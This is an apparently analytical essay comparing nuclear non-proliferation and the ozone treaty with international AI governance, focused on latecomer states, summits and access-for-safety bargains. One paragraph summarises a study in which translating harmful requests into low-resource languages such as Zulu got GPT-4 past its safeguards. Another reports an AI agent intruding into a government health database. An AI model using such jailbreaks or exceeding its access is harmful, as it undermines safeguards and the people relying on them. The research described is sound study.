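India, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, shows how much nuclear help an outsider could get. Canada agreed in 1955 to build it a 40-megawatt research reactor called CIRUS. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) reports that India promised to use the reactor and its material only for peaceful purposes. Canada supplied half of the first uranium fuel, and the United States supplied the other half and the reactor's heavy water. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful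 nuclear explosion. The suppliers had relied on India's promise, and the IAEA had not inspected the reactor.

The test led the suppliers to tighten their terms. In *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, a 2005 talk, Leventhal of the Nuclear Control Institute credits the reactor, and the discovery that America had secretly helped supply it, with bringing about the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act let American companies export reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear facilities, not just the imported ones. The main exporting countries had meanwhile formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which adopted the same condition in 1992. The United States also pressed its allies to cancel particular sales or add safeguards, and in the 1970s it fully or partly succeeded with planned exports of enrichment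 or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

These controls lowered O for any country that refused inspections, but the group took 18 years after India's test to adopt full-scope safeguards. In 2008 it exempted India, at Washington's urging. India put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and kept the other eight, along with its weapons, closed to inspectors. It can now import uranium, including from Canada. Treaty members that gave up the bomb for the same access had reason to feel cheated.

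The older complaint is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes unequal duties. States without nuclear weapons argue that they have kept their promise not to acquire them, while the nuclear powers have not kept theirs to pursue disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. Developing countries also object that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts technology that Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them.

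The NPT's members hold a conference every five years or so to review the treaty, and the last three failed to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes the latest failure, in May. The United States insisted that the text say Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the three conferences broke down over a single regional issue, and thinks that review conferences should not focus on such issues.

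The failures are therefore weak evidence that the bargain is collapsing, and members still said at the conference that they supported the treaty. But the attacks on Iran affect the value of membership. A government that accepts inspections might expect some protection in return, and two nuclear-armed states bombed sites that Iran had opened to inspectors. Western governments reply that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found members still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the treaty's three main subjects.

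### Does help with nuclear energy spread the bomb?

The NPT rewards countries for giving up the bomb with technology that could help them build one. Researchers disagree about how dangerous this is.

For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. Case studies of India and Pakistan supported these statistical findings, and Fuhrmann concluded that any form of nuclear assistance can be misused.

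Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, examined whether countries with nuclear power stations were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether the country had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme.

| | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
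| Without a working power reactor | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| With a working power reactor | 0.17% | 592 |
| Without a power reactor, finished or unfinished | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| With a power reactor, finished or unfinished | 0.51% | 780 |

Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme. If reactors under construction also count, countries with reactors were more than twice as likely as others to start one, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Richer industrial countries are more likely to build nuclear power stations and better able to build bombs, so Miller ran nine regressions, most of which controlled for wealth, industry or politics. Reactors lowered the likelihood of a weapons programme in seven of them, but the effect was not statistically significant in any. In the model that counted reactors under construction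 and controlled for wealth and industry, having a nuclear energy programme raised the odds of seeking a bomb by 40 per cent, while industrial capacity raised them about sevenfold.

Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. His percentages imply only about 15 new weapons programmes in the data set. About four of them began in countries that had a reactor operating or under construction, and only one in a country with a working reactor. Reclassifying one or two cases could change the result. The data cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but they are better evidence against a very large one. Twenty-eight countries, including Japan, Finland and both Germanys, had nuclear energy programmes and never sought a bomb.

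He also found that, among countries that sought the bomb, four of the nine with an energy programme eventually got it, compared with three of the eight without one. North Korea is hard to classify because an international consortium started building a power reactor there in 2002 and stopped the next year. Counting it as having an energy programme changes the success rates to 50 per cent with a programme and 29 per cent without.

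Miller offers two reasons why nuclear energy programmes might discourage countries from seeking nuclear weapons even as they make them more capable of building them. Foreign equipment, known sites and inspectors make a hidden weapons programme easier to find. Countries with nuclear power stations also have more to lose from sanctions, because most depend on imported fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

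Iraq, an NPT member, acquired enrichment technology largely in secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. The CIA reported in 1983 that it could not identify a weapons programme, partly because it expected Iraq to need a large foreign reactor. Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapons capability when the 1991 Gulf War stopped it. Iraq expected to escape notice, so the risk of losing trade did not deter it from breaking its promise.

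The two studies differ mainly in what they count. Fuhrmann includes every kind of cooperation, so CIRUS, a research reactor, is part of his evidence. Miller counts only power reactors that countries ran or were building. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power station. Five of these (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) sought nuclear weapons at some point. Their weapons programmes can strengthen the link Fuhrmann finds, but Miller counts all five as countries without nuclear energy.

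Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since some governments may have sought peaceful nuclear help because they already wanted a bomb. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. In his own book, Matthew Kroenig had linked proliferation to the most sensitive transfers, namely enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs.

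Both findings can be true, because nuclear help gives a country skills, while a large power programme also brings inspectors, foreign fuel and something to lose. If so, the proliferation risk depends on the terms of supply, which could get worse. A Belfer Center policy brief based on Miller's article warns that America's shrinking nuclear industry leaves the country less able to enforce the rules through trade. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, written with CSIS, predicts that sanctions will lose force as countries learn to limit their effects.

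### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In the upper atmosphere they destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Rich countries used most CFCs in the 1980s, but emissions from China and India could have replaced theirs as more people there bought refrigerators. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India at first resisted joining the Montreal Protocol, the treaty restricting CFCs, and planned to expand its CFC production and use.

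The protocol's designers changed every term of the participation condition. They lowered C by giving developing countries that used little of the chemicals ten extra years to meet the limits, though the final targets were the same as for rich countries. They lowered O by having members agree not to trade CFCs, or products that contained them, with non-members. They raised T in 1990 by creating the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of compliance, such as converting a refrigerator factory. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million and would rise to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

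In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) gives most of the credit to the trade ban, which members never had to use. The threat was believable because members had their own reason to carry it out. If they cut production while outsiders did not, factories and sales would move to the outsiders, a problem economists call leakage.

Barrett also argues in his earlier article that payments alone do almost nothing to make a treaty enforceable, because somebody has to make the rich countries keep paying. He says the payments made joining attractive to poor countries and made the threat of a trade ban fair, since countries that could not afford to comply would otherwise suffer for being poor. The trade ban and the fund arrived at almost the same time, so the dates don't show how much each contributed. India's resistance before 1990 suggests that the money mattered to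 at least one large country.

As more countries joined, the market outside the treaty shrank and staying out became less attractive, as in the worked example. Every UN member now belongs to the protocol. Members have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls, and the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level within a few decades, according to the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund by July 2007, a small sum for this result.

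Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been good but not perfect. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, the other members indicated that they would restrict trade with it, and Russia backed down. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. They detected the rise by measuring the air, without inspecting factories. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery.

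Treaties that require little can easily get high membership and good compliance. Barrett's example is the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. China and India joined because it did not require them to cut emissions, and Russia received a surplus of emission rights. Canada had a real target, missed it by a wide margin and faced no effective penalty. An AI treaty could likewise have 190 signatures and do little to restrain its members.

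### Why payment worked better for chemicals

Factories could replace CFCs with cheap substitutes that did the same job, so a country that complied lost little except the cost of conversion, which the fund could calculate and pay. A government that fears its neighbour has no such substitute for a bomb. The nearest one is an ally's protection, which a fund cannot guarantee. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for reactor fuel, American money and assurances about its borders. Russia, which had given one of those assurances, invaded in 2014.

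Nuclear assistance can also make it easier for a state to break the promise it made in exchange. Miller notes that Iran used the NPT's right to peaceful technology to justify acquiring equipment that can make material for a bomb. By contrast, converting a refrigerator factory under the ozone treaty does not make it better at producing CFCs. The participation condition has to hold every year, not only when a state signs, and each transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology increases what a state could do if it left the treaty.

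Suppliers' interests also differed between the two treaties. Barrett points out that the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so they stood to gain new sales from the Montreal Protocol. Countries that export reactors lose business when they turn away a risky customer, and a rival may make the sale instead. The protocol also held rich and poor countries to the same final obligations and required rich countries to act first, whereas the NPT lets five countries keep the weapons it forbids to its other members.

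### What AI shares with each

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Ozone-destroying chemicals | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Enrichment and reprocessing serve both power stations and bombs | The substitutes are little use for breaking the rule | The same weights can write letters and malware |
| Suppliers | A few countries export reactors and fuel | A few large companies made most CFCs at first | Very few for advanced chips, many for open-weight models |
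| Inspection | Inspectors can count material at known sites, but secret plants are hard to find | Scientists can detect cheating in the air | Large data centres are hard to hide, but copied weights are easy to hide |
| Copying | Every reactor and kilogram of fuel costs money | Somebody has to make every tonne | Copies of weights cost almost nothing |

AI most resembles nuclear technology in having both civilian and military uses, and helping other countries acquire it raises similar worries. But a country with a nuclear power station needs new fuel regularly, which gives its suppliers influence over it for decades, while a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. Open-weight models therefore give latecomers the skills Fuhrmann worried about, without the inspections and continuing dependence that Miller found reassuring.

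Chips and closed models are more like reactor fuel, because countries that use them keep depending on their suppliers. But refusing closed models to a state that rejects safety rules would lower O only slightly, since open models are only months behind and good enough for most ministries. In the worked example, publishers of open weights are the large supplier outside the treaty.

A supplier agreement on AI would therefore need both American and Chinese developers. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War because neither wanted its client states to have the bomb. American and Chinese companies have less reason to cooperate while their countries are competing for the same customers. Even with an agreement, developers could withhold only future releases.

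Inspection would also be harder for an AI treaty than for the nuclear or ozone treaty. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and a data centre of that size draws enough power for others to notice. Draft treaties therefore rely on tracking the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one such draft, and it would offer members access to AI infrastructure and threaten holdouts with sanctions. But someone who uses an existing model for an attack needs far fewer chips, and testing the atmosphere will not reveal the attack. By Barrett's argument, a strong enough penalty for leaving would also deter cheating, but only cheating that other members can see.

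AI resembles the ozone case more than the nuclear one in that a safer substitute could meet most latecomers' needs. Most want AI for tax letters, farming advice and clinic records, and a model with no unusual hacking ability does these jobs just as well. Such a model would be a cheap substitute if developers can remove the dangerous abilities without much harm to the others. Rich countries could pay for the computing power to run it, as the Multilateral Fund paid to convert factories. This would do little to persuade a government that wants AI for its army, but few latecomers seem to want open models mainly for that purpose.

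The fairness of AI limits would depend on who has to give something up. If every country had to stop its companies from publishing the weights of models above some level of hacking ability, the duty would fall first on China and the United States, as the duty to cut CFCs fell first on rich countries. If those two kept the most dangerous models for themselves and forbade everyone else to build them, latecomers would have the same complaint that states without nuclear weapons make about the NPT.

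## Latecomer states in AI safety negotiations

Governments have not yet struck a bargain over AI like the ones in the nuclear and ozone treaties. They have held summits, passed UN resolutions and founded one new organisation. For several years, most latecomer states took no part in richer countries' discussions of AI risks.

### Who has been in the room

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) counts how many of seven AI initiatives outside the UN each member state had joined. These included the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, a G7 ministers' statement, the drafting group for a Council of Europe treaty, and the statements from the first two AI safety summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven. Of the 193 UN members, 118 had joined none.

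| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The choice of initiatives explains part of this. Only G7 members could join a G7 statement. The count also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which were open to almost all states. But the count does show how few latecomers belonged to the forums that rich countries had set up, which did most of the early work on dangerous capabilities.

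Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 28 countries signed its declaration, including China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also welcomed help for developing countries to build AI skills, so access was on the agenda from the start. In Seoul six months later, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, but China, which attended, did not sign.

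France dropped "safety" from the title of the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025 with India as co-chair. About 60 countries and organisations signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Vice-President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. India hosted the fourth summit a year later, the first in a developing country. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The 87 include twelve African countries, but not Nigeria, which signed at Bletchley, or South Africa.

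The network of government bodies that test AI models began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members. Kenya was the only African founder and the only one that is not rich. India set up an AI safety institute two months later. The network gives a few latecomers contact with people who test frontier models, but Kenya had no institute like Britain's when it joined, and joining did not give it one.

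The first forum on AI governance open to every UN member met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. By then, poorer countries could in principle attend as easily as rich ones, but it was much less clear what they could get from attending.

### What the texts contain

| Text | On access | On safety | What binds |
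|---|---|---|---|
| US-led General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Calls for funding, training, and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | Encourages testing before release; calls for an end to uses that cannot comply with human rights law | Nothing |
| China-led General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | Encourages much the same help, in more detail | General support for safe systems; no request for testing | Nothing, beyond a report by the Secretary-General |
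| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Takes note of a voluntary charter on access | Recognises the importance of security and voluntary industry measures | Nothing |
| Co-chairs' summary of the Geneva dialogue, September 2026 | Calls investment and access to technology essential | Stresses human rights and the protection of children | Nothing; states did not negotiate it |
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), July 2026 | Aims to widen access and support open source | Aims for "beneficial, safe and fair" AI | A treaty, with no safety duties in the official summary |

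The first UN General Assembly resolution on AI shows how hard it already was to separate safety from access. The United States tabled it on 11 March 2024 with 55 sponsors, ten of them African. Ten days later the Assembly adopted it without a vote, with the backing of more than 120 countries besides the United States (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). Much of the resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), deals with development, including help for poorer countries with data, computing power and buying AI systems. It asks that safety standards "promote, not hinder" digital transformation and fair access. It also asks for testing, but says each state should follow its own priorities.

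The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), led by China, asks for laboratories, training centres and more finance, but every operative phrase on access begins with a verb such as "encourages" or "calls upon". In it, governments acknowledge that open models bring risks as well as benefits, but they don't set out how to address the risks. They also call for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which fits China's complaints about American export controls. The United States still backed the resolution, which had over 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador thanked Washington and criticised its planned curbs on investment in Chinese AI in the same remarks.

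Both resolutions exclude military AI and repeat the phrase "on mutually agreed terms", which left drug companies free to refuse to share their know-how under the Pandemic Agreement. Nvidia or OpenAI could refuse on the same grounds.

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "safety". The closest it comes is a paragraph on "secure and trusted AI", which supports voluntary measures by industry. Its promises on access are just as weak. Signatories only "take note" of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which the declaration describes as voluntary and non-binding, so endorsing the text did not entitle governments to any chips.

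The two co-chairs of the Geneva meeting, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary of it. They saw agreement that poorer countries need what UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* calls "capacity, not access alone". According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, many speakers wanted developing countries to be able to shape and govern AI as well as use it. The summary describes latecomers' needs more fully than either 2024 resolution does, but it records a discussion and commits no one to anything.

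WAICO is the only body in the table based on a treaty. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam joined the original 29 signatories at the end of July 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes aims and a headquarters in Shanghai but mentions no duty to test a model or delay its release. The organisation will work on common technical standards and support for open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet countries. These standards could eventually include safety tests.

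*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) reports that participants in a July discussion described the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. They also said that it had few African members. However, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (TNW, 2026), based on Reuters, reports that ten of the first 29 were African. If that figure is right, the participants were wrong about membership. Their criticism of WAICO's commitments is stronger, since Xi Jinping's reported pledges to developing countries did not include chips.

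### Does demand for access weaken safety rules?

One hypothesis is that latecomers' demands draw attention away from safety. Latecomers want computing power and training, so as more of them join the talks, safety becomes one item on a development agenda. The opposite hypothesis is that most states will keep safety rules only if they get access to AI in return. This applies the participation condition to AI. If a text offered latecomers nothing, few would sign it, or they would sign without changing what they do.

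The summits seem to favour the first hypothesis. Governments warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, where latecomers were a selected minority, but did not mention safety in New Delhi, where latecomers were most of the signatories. The Geneva consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, also seem to support the hypothesis. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

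The timing fits less well with the view that latecomer states weakened support for safety rules. France took "safety" out of the summit's title a year before India hosted one. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States removed the word from its institute's name that June. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned at a Security Council meeting in September 2026 that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States, which has the most frontier developers, would probably have blocked binding rules even if Kenya and Indonesia had made no demands.

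The New Delhi text is also a poor example of latecomers trading safety for access, because they got so little access. A simpler explanation for its weak demands is that the text had to be acceptable to Washington, Beijing and Moscow. This is plausible because geopolitical disputes have held up other negotiations, such as those at the WTO.

The American resolution is weak evidence for the second hypothesis. The number of sponsors more than doubled in ten days, and the resolution kept its clauses on testing, so latecomers evidently did not object to safety language that came with promises of help. But sponsoring a resolution commits a government to almost nothing, so this shows little more than that one resolution can cover both safety and help. The rapid growth of WAICO is even weaker evidence, because its members accepted an offer of cooperation that, as far as China has described it, came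 without safety rules.

A better test would be an offer of chips or models on condition that a state accepts a safety duty. No supplier has made such an offer on a large scale. The Emirates accepted conditions for their chips, but those mainly concerned China. Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supply chains in chips, AI and rare earths, asks its members to cooperate on supply, not on model safety. Tanner and colleagues report that many of its 24 signatories want assurances of continued access to American frontier models because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. The group includes Germany and the Netherlands, so the fear of losing access is not confined to poor countries.

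Brazil's record is hard to reconcile with the first hypothesis. It signed the Bletchley declaration, sponsored the American resolution, endorsed the New Delhi declaration and joined WAICO as a founding member. President Lula has argued that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for the very rich, so he objects to both unequal access and misuse. Brazil's senate passed a bill to regulate risky AI systems in December 2024.

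India emphasizes growth. "Innovation over restraint" is one of the principles in the AI guidelines its government published in November 2025, and the New Delhi declaration reflects the same priorities. The African Union's 2024 continental strategy makes addressing risks one of its five areas of work, alongside using AI's benefits, building skills, attracting investment and cooperating. Cai and Guan classify most of the Union's members as putting development first. They place the Southeast Asian countries in a group that tries to balance several sets of rules, and India, Brazil and the Gulf states in a group that wants to shape its own rules.

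China's government presents access to AI as a principle. Its 2025 action plan, reproduced in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an "international public good". Xi described WAICO as an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Such claims make it politically harder for Beijing to restrict its open models.

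### Seats at the table or the means to use them

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua. Cai and Guan argue that inclusion should be measured by "capability provision" and not by "seats at the table". By this they mean that a government can evaluate a model, regulate what its ministries buy, build datasets and get computing power. They point out that giving a country these abilities is much harder than adding it to a list of signatories.

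Bhutan and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but endorsing it presumably left Bhutan no better able to test an AI model. That ability matters for safety because a government that cannot evaluate a model cannot tell whether its supplier has kept a promise about it. Some kinds of help, such as training testers, are therefore useful to both sides of the argument about access. The safety benefit of supplying a cluster of chips without conditions is less obvious.

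A country without a seat has to accept whatever capabilities others think it needs. The advisory body also argues that rules need wide membership to work, because AI crosses borders and a company can move to wherever the rules are weakest. Seats helped poor countries in the ozone negotiations, where India's reluctance to join gave it bargaining power. Cai and Guan work at a Shanghai university, and their standard favours the kind of help that China says it offers. By that standard, however, WAICO has not yet done much. The Brookings participants thought China had built more capacity abroad through its open models than through diplomacy.

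### What delegations mean by safety

Delegates who agree that AI should be safe may have different dangers in mind. At Bletchley the main concern was that a very capable model could escape human control or help someone make a weapon. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, asked in a Shanghai speech for AI that fights online fraud, scams and human trafficking instead of helping them, according to a machine-generated digest by Caixin Global (2026). Thai police already face these crimes, as large criminal scam centres operate in Southeast Asia.

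Some latecomer states worry about AI systems that fail because they weren't built for local users. A health assistant that misreads a question in Acholi, for example, could give dangerous advice. Developers in California may never notice, since few of their testers speak the language. A ministry of health sees fixing this as safety work, but a delegate focused on biological weapons may see it as a request for development aid.

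This difference affects what we can conclude from the Geneva survey. A government that ranked capacity-building first may want people who can find such failures, or police who can recognise a cloned voice. Some of what seems to be a development agenda is therefore a safety agenda with different priorities about which harms to prevent. Other parts are not, since a subsidised data centre does nothing for safety unless somebody uses it for that purpose.

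Local-language safety and catastrophic misuse also overlap more than the arguments between delegations suggest. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach, of Brown University, translated harmful requests into languages with little digital text, such as Zulu. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 79 per cent of the requests when they tried several such languages in turn, against under 1 per cent in English. Newer models are probably better protected, but the result shows how a weakness that mainly affects Zulu speakers could help an attacker anywhere. The network of government institutes later tested models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. Kenya could contribute knowledge of Swahili to those tests that Britain lacked.

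Countries divide along different lines on human rights. At Geneva, neither the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, nor Japan mentioned human rights in its statement, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. Uruguay joined the EU and Australia in asking for AI based on human rights law. *Dialogue as Governance* argues that universal access is the one theme that could produce commitments, provided that countries also gain the ability to set conditions on that access.

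Harm to children comes closest to a shared concern. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) singles it out among the co-chairs' themes, and G7 leaders had adopted measures on it in June. Most governments can recognise the harm without sophisticated tests, and no delegation wants to defend it. Agreement on child safety may not extend to hacking or biology, where the dangerous abilities are often also useful and rules would limit what the leading companies can sell.

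Civil society groups at Geneva proposed a list of bans, including on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, and AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. Governments did not adopt the list.

### Why a latecomer might fear highly capable AI

Latecomers have reasons to want limits on the most capable models, even though none of them builds one. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia had no frontier developer to regulate and could not have prevented the agent's release or testing. A poorer state might not have noticed the intrusion.

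Latecomers also stand to lose if AI concentrates power in the United States and China. If developers there lost control of an advanced system, people in other countries would face the consequences without having had a say in the risk.

The participation condition suggests that latecomers should favour strict rules for frontier developers and resist rules that close off the models they can download. A limit on training or releasing the most dangerous closed models would place almost no burden on Peru, because no Peruvian company makes them. A ban on publishing capable open weights would burden Peruvian developers, who use them. Latecomers could therefore support limits on frontier developers without being paid, but would probably need payment to support a ban on open weights.

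There is some sign of the first kind of support. France, which has no AI company equal to the leading American ones, called the September meeting at which the Security Council first took up the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. French diplomats argued that such models spread knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. Mentions are a crude measure of support, though, and the UN's account of the speeches lists fair access alongside control and accountability.

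The argument has two weaknesses. First, slower progress at the frontier would also delay the cheaper and better models that latecomers expect to copy later, and in a country with few doctors, people could die because of that delay. Second, many governments may fear these systems but see no point in using their influence on them. For example, a statement by Malawi would hardly change OpenAI's plans, but a request for help with the Chichewa language might succeed. These governments' priorities in Geneva could therefore reflect what they think they can get more than what they fear.

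### After the signature

Signing, legislating and complying are separate steps, and there is less on record for each successive one. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is meant to bind the countries that ratify it. The European Union ratified it in May 2026. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Canada, Georgia, Israel and Japan as signatories that have not ratified. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Georgia are candidates for EU membership, so the prospect of joining a large market may have mattered more to them than the convention's contents.

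Some latecomers have passed laws without waiting for an international deal. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 and includes safety duties for developers of very large models. Kazakhstan and Vietnam, which later signed the WAICO agreement, adopted AI laws in late 2025. India decided that its existing laws were enough for now, but in 2025 it proposed rules requiring platforms to label synthetic images and video. These choices follow national worries and ambitions more closely than summit declarations. The EU, which has the most detailed AI law, has postponed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months.

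A law on dangerous models also requires people who can test them. American officials can access unreleased models through voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a June 2026 executive order provides for up to 30 days of access before release. Most latecomers have no such agreement and few people who could do the testing. They depend on what developers publish about themselves and on tests by the American and British institutes, which concentrate on hacking and weapons. At Geneva a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests. A country that joined could still struggle to judge whether the results were sound.

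Almost nothing is known about compliance, partly because the texts contain few obligations that a government could break. The advisory body observed in 2024 that "compliance often rests on voluntarism", and no inspectors have been appointed since. The clearest promises came from 16 companies, which agreed in Seoul to publish plans for managing severe risks. G42, a latecomer company from the Emirates, published one in 2025. Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, also signed but did not keep the promise, releasing GLM-5.2 two years after signing without a published safety framework for the model. Two companies are far too few to show that latecomers generally keep such promises better.

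The second Global Dialogue will meet in New York on 3–4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Their task is to move from a summary towards shared positions on the most important subjects. According to the Brookings participants, the General Assembly has authorised only this one further session, so any follow-up on what governments do afterwards would need a new mandate.

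## Proposals to exchange AI access for safety commitments

No supplier has yet offered latecomer states AI on a large scale in return for safety commitments, but researchers and UN officials have drawn up several plans for sharing it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) gives three reasons to share AI: to speed up growth in poorer countries, to let those countries shape the technology they depend on, and to serve the interests of leading states, for example by drawing others into safety agreements. Only the last reason involves an exchange; a donor who wants faster growth, for example, need not ask for anything in return.

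| Design | What latecomers get | What they must do | Who pays | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | Computing time, training, data | Use them for approved purposes | Governments, donors, cloud companies | The cloud provider |
| Structured access | Use of a closed model on its developer's servers | Follow the developer's rules | Users, or a government that subsidises them | The developer |
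| Shared income | Cash or dividends | Usually nothing | AI companies or their governments | Whoever distributes the money |
| Chips for Peace | Chips, subsidised models, training or cash | Regulate frontier AI and help keep it from non-members | The countries that gain most from AI | Inspectors, other members, intelligence agencies |
| Global Fund for AI | Grants for basic capacity | Reach agreed capacity targets | Voluntary donors | Independent reviewers |
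| Tiered release | Weights of models that pass safety tests | Do without the weights that fail | Developers | Testing institutes |
| Help with evaluation | Training and test sets | Nothing | Donors and testing institutes | The country's own testers |
| Treaty to halt superintelligence | Existing AI and monitored computing | Limit training, research and unmonitored chips | Members, with AI companies bearing much of the cost | The United States, China and a joint technical body |

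### Why a shorter lag raises the price of joining

Good open-weight models make the participation condition harder to meet, because they make staying out more attractive. Take an invented country for which access to the best AI is worth $10 million a year, and suppose that the safety rules cost it $3 million. If it refuses the rules, leaders withhold their closed models and it uses open ones, which are L months behind. Suppose also that a model loses half its value to this country for every 12 months it trails the frontier. The value of staying outside is then, in millions of dollars a year:

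O = 10 × 2^(−L/12)

The leaders' leverage is 10 − O, the highest cost that the country would accept without being paid.

| Lag of open models | Value of staying outside | Leaders' leverage | Payment needed if the rules cost $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
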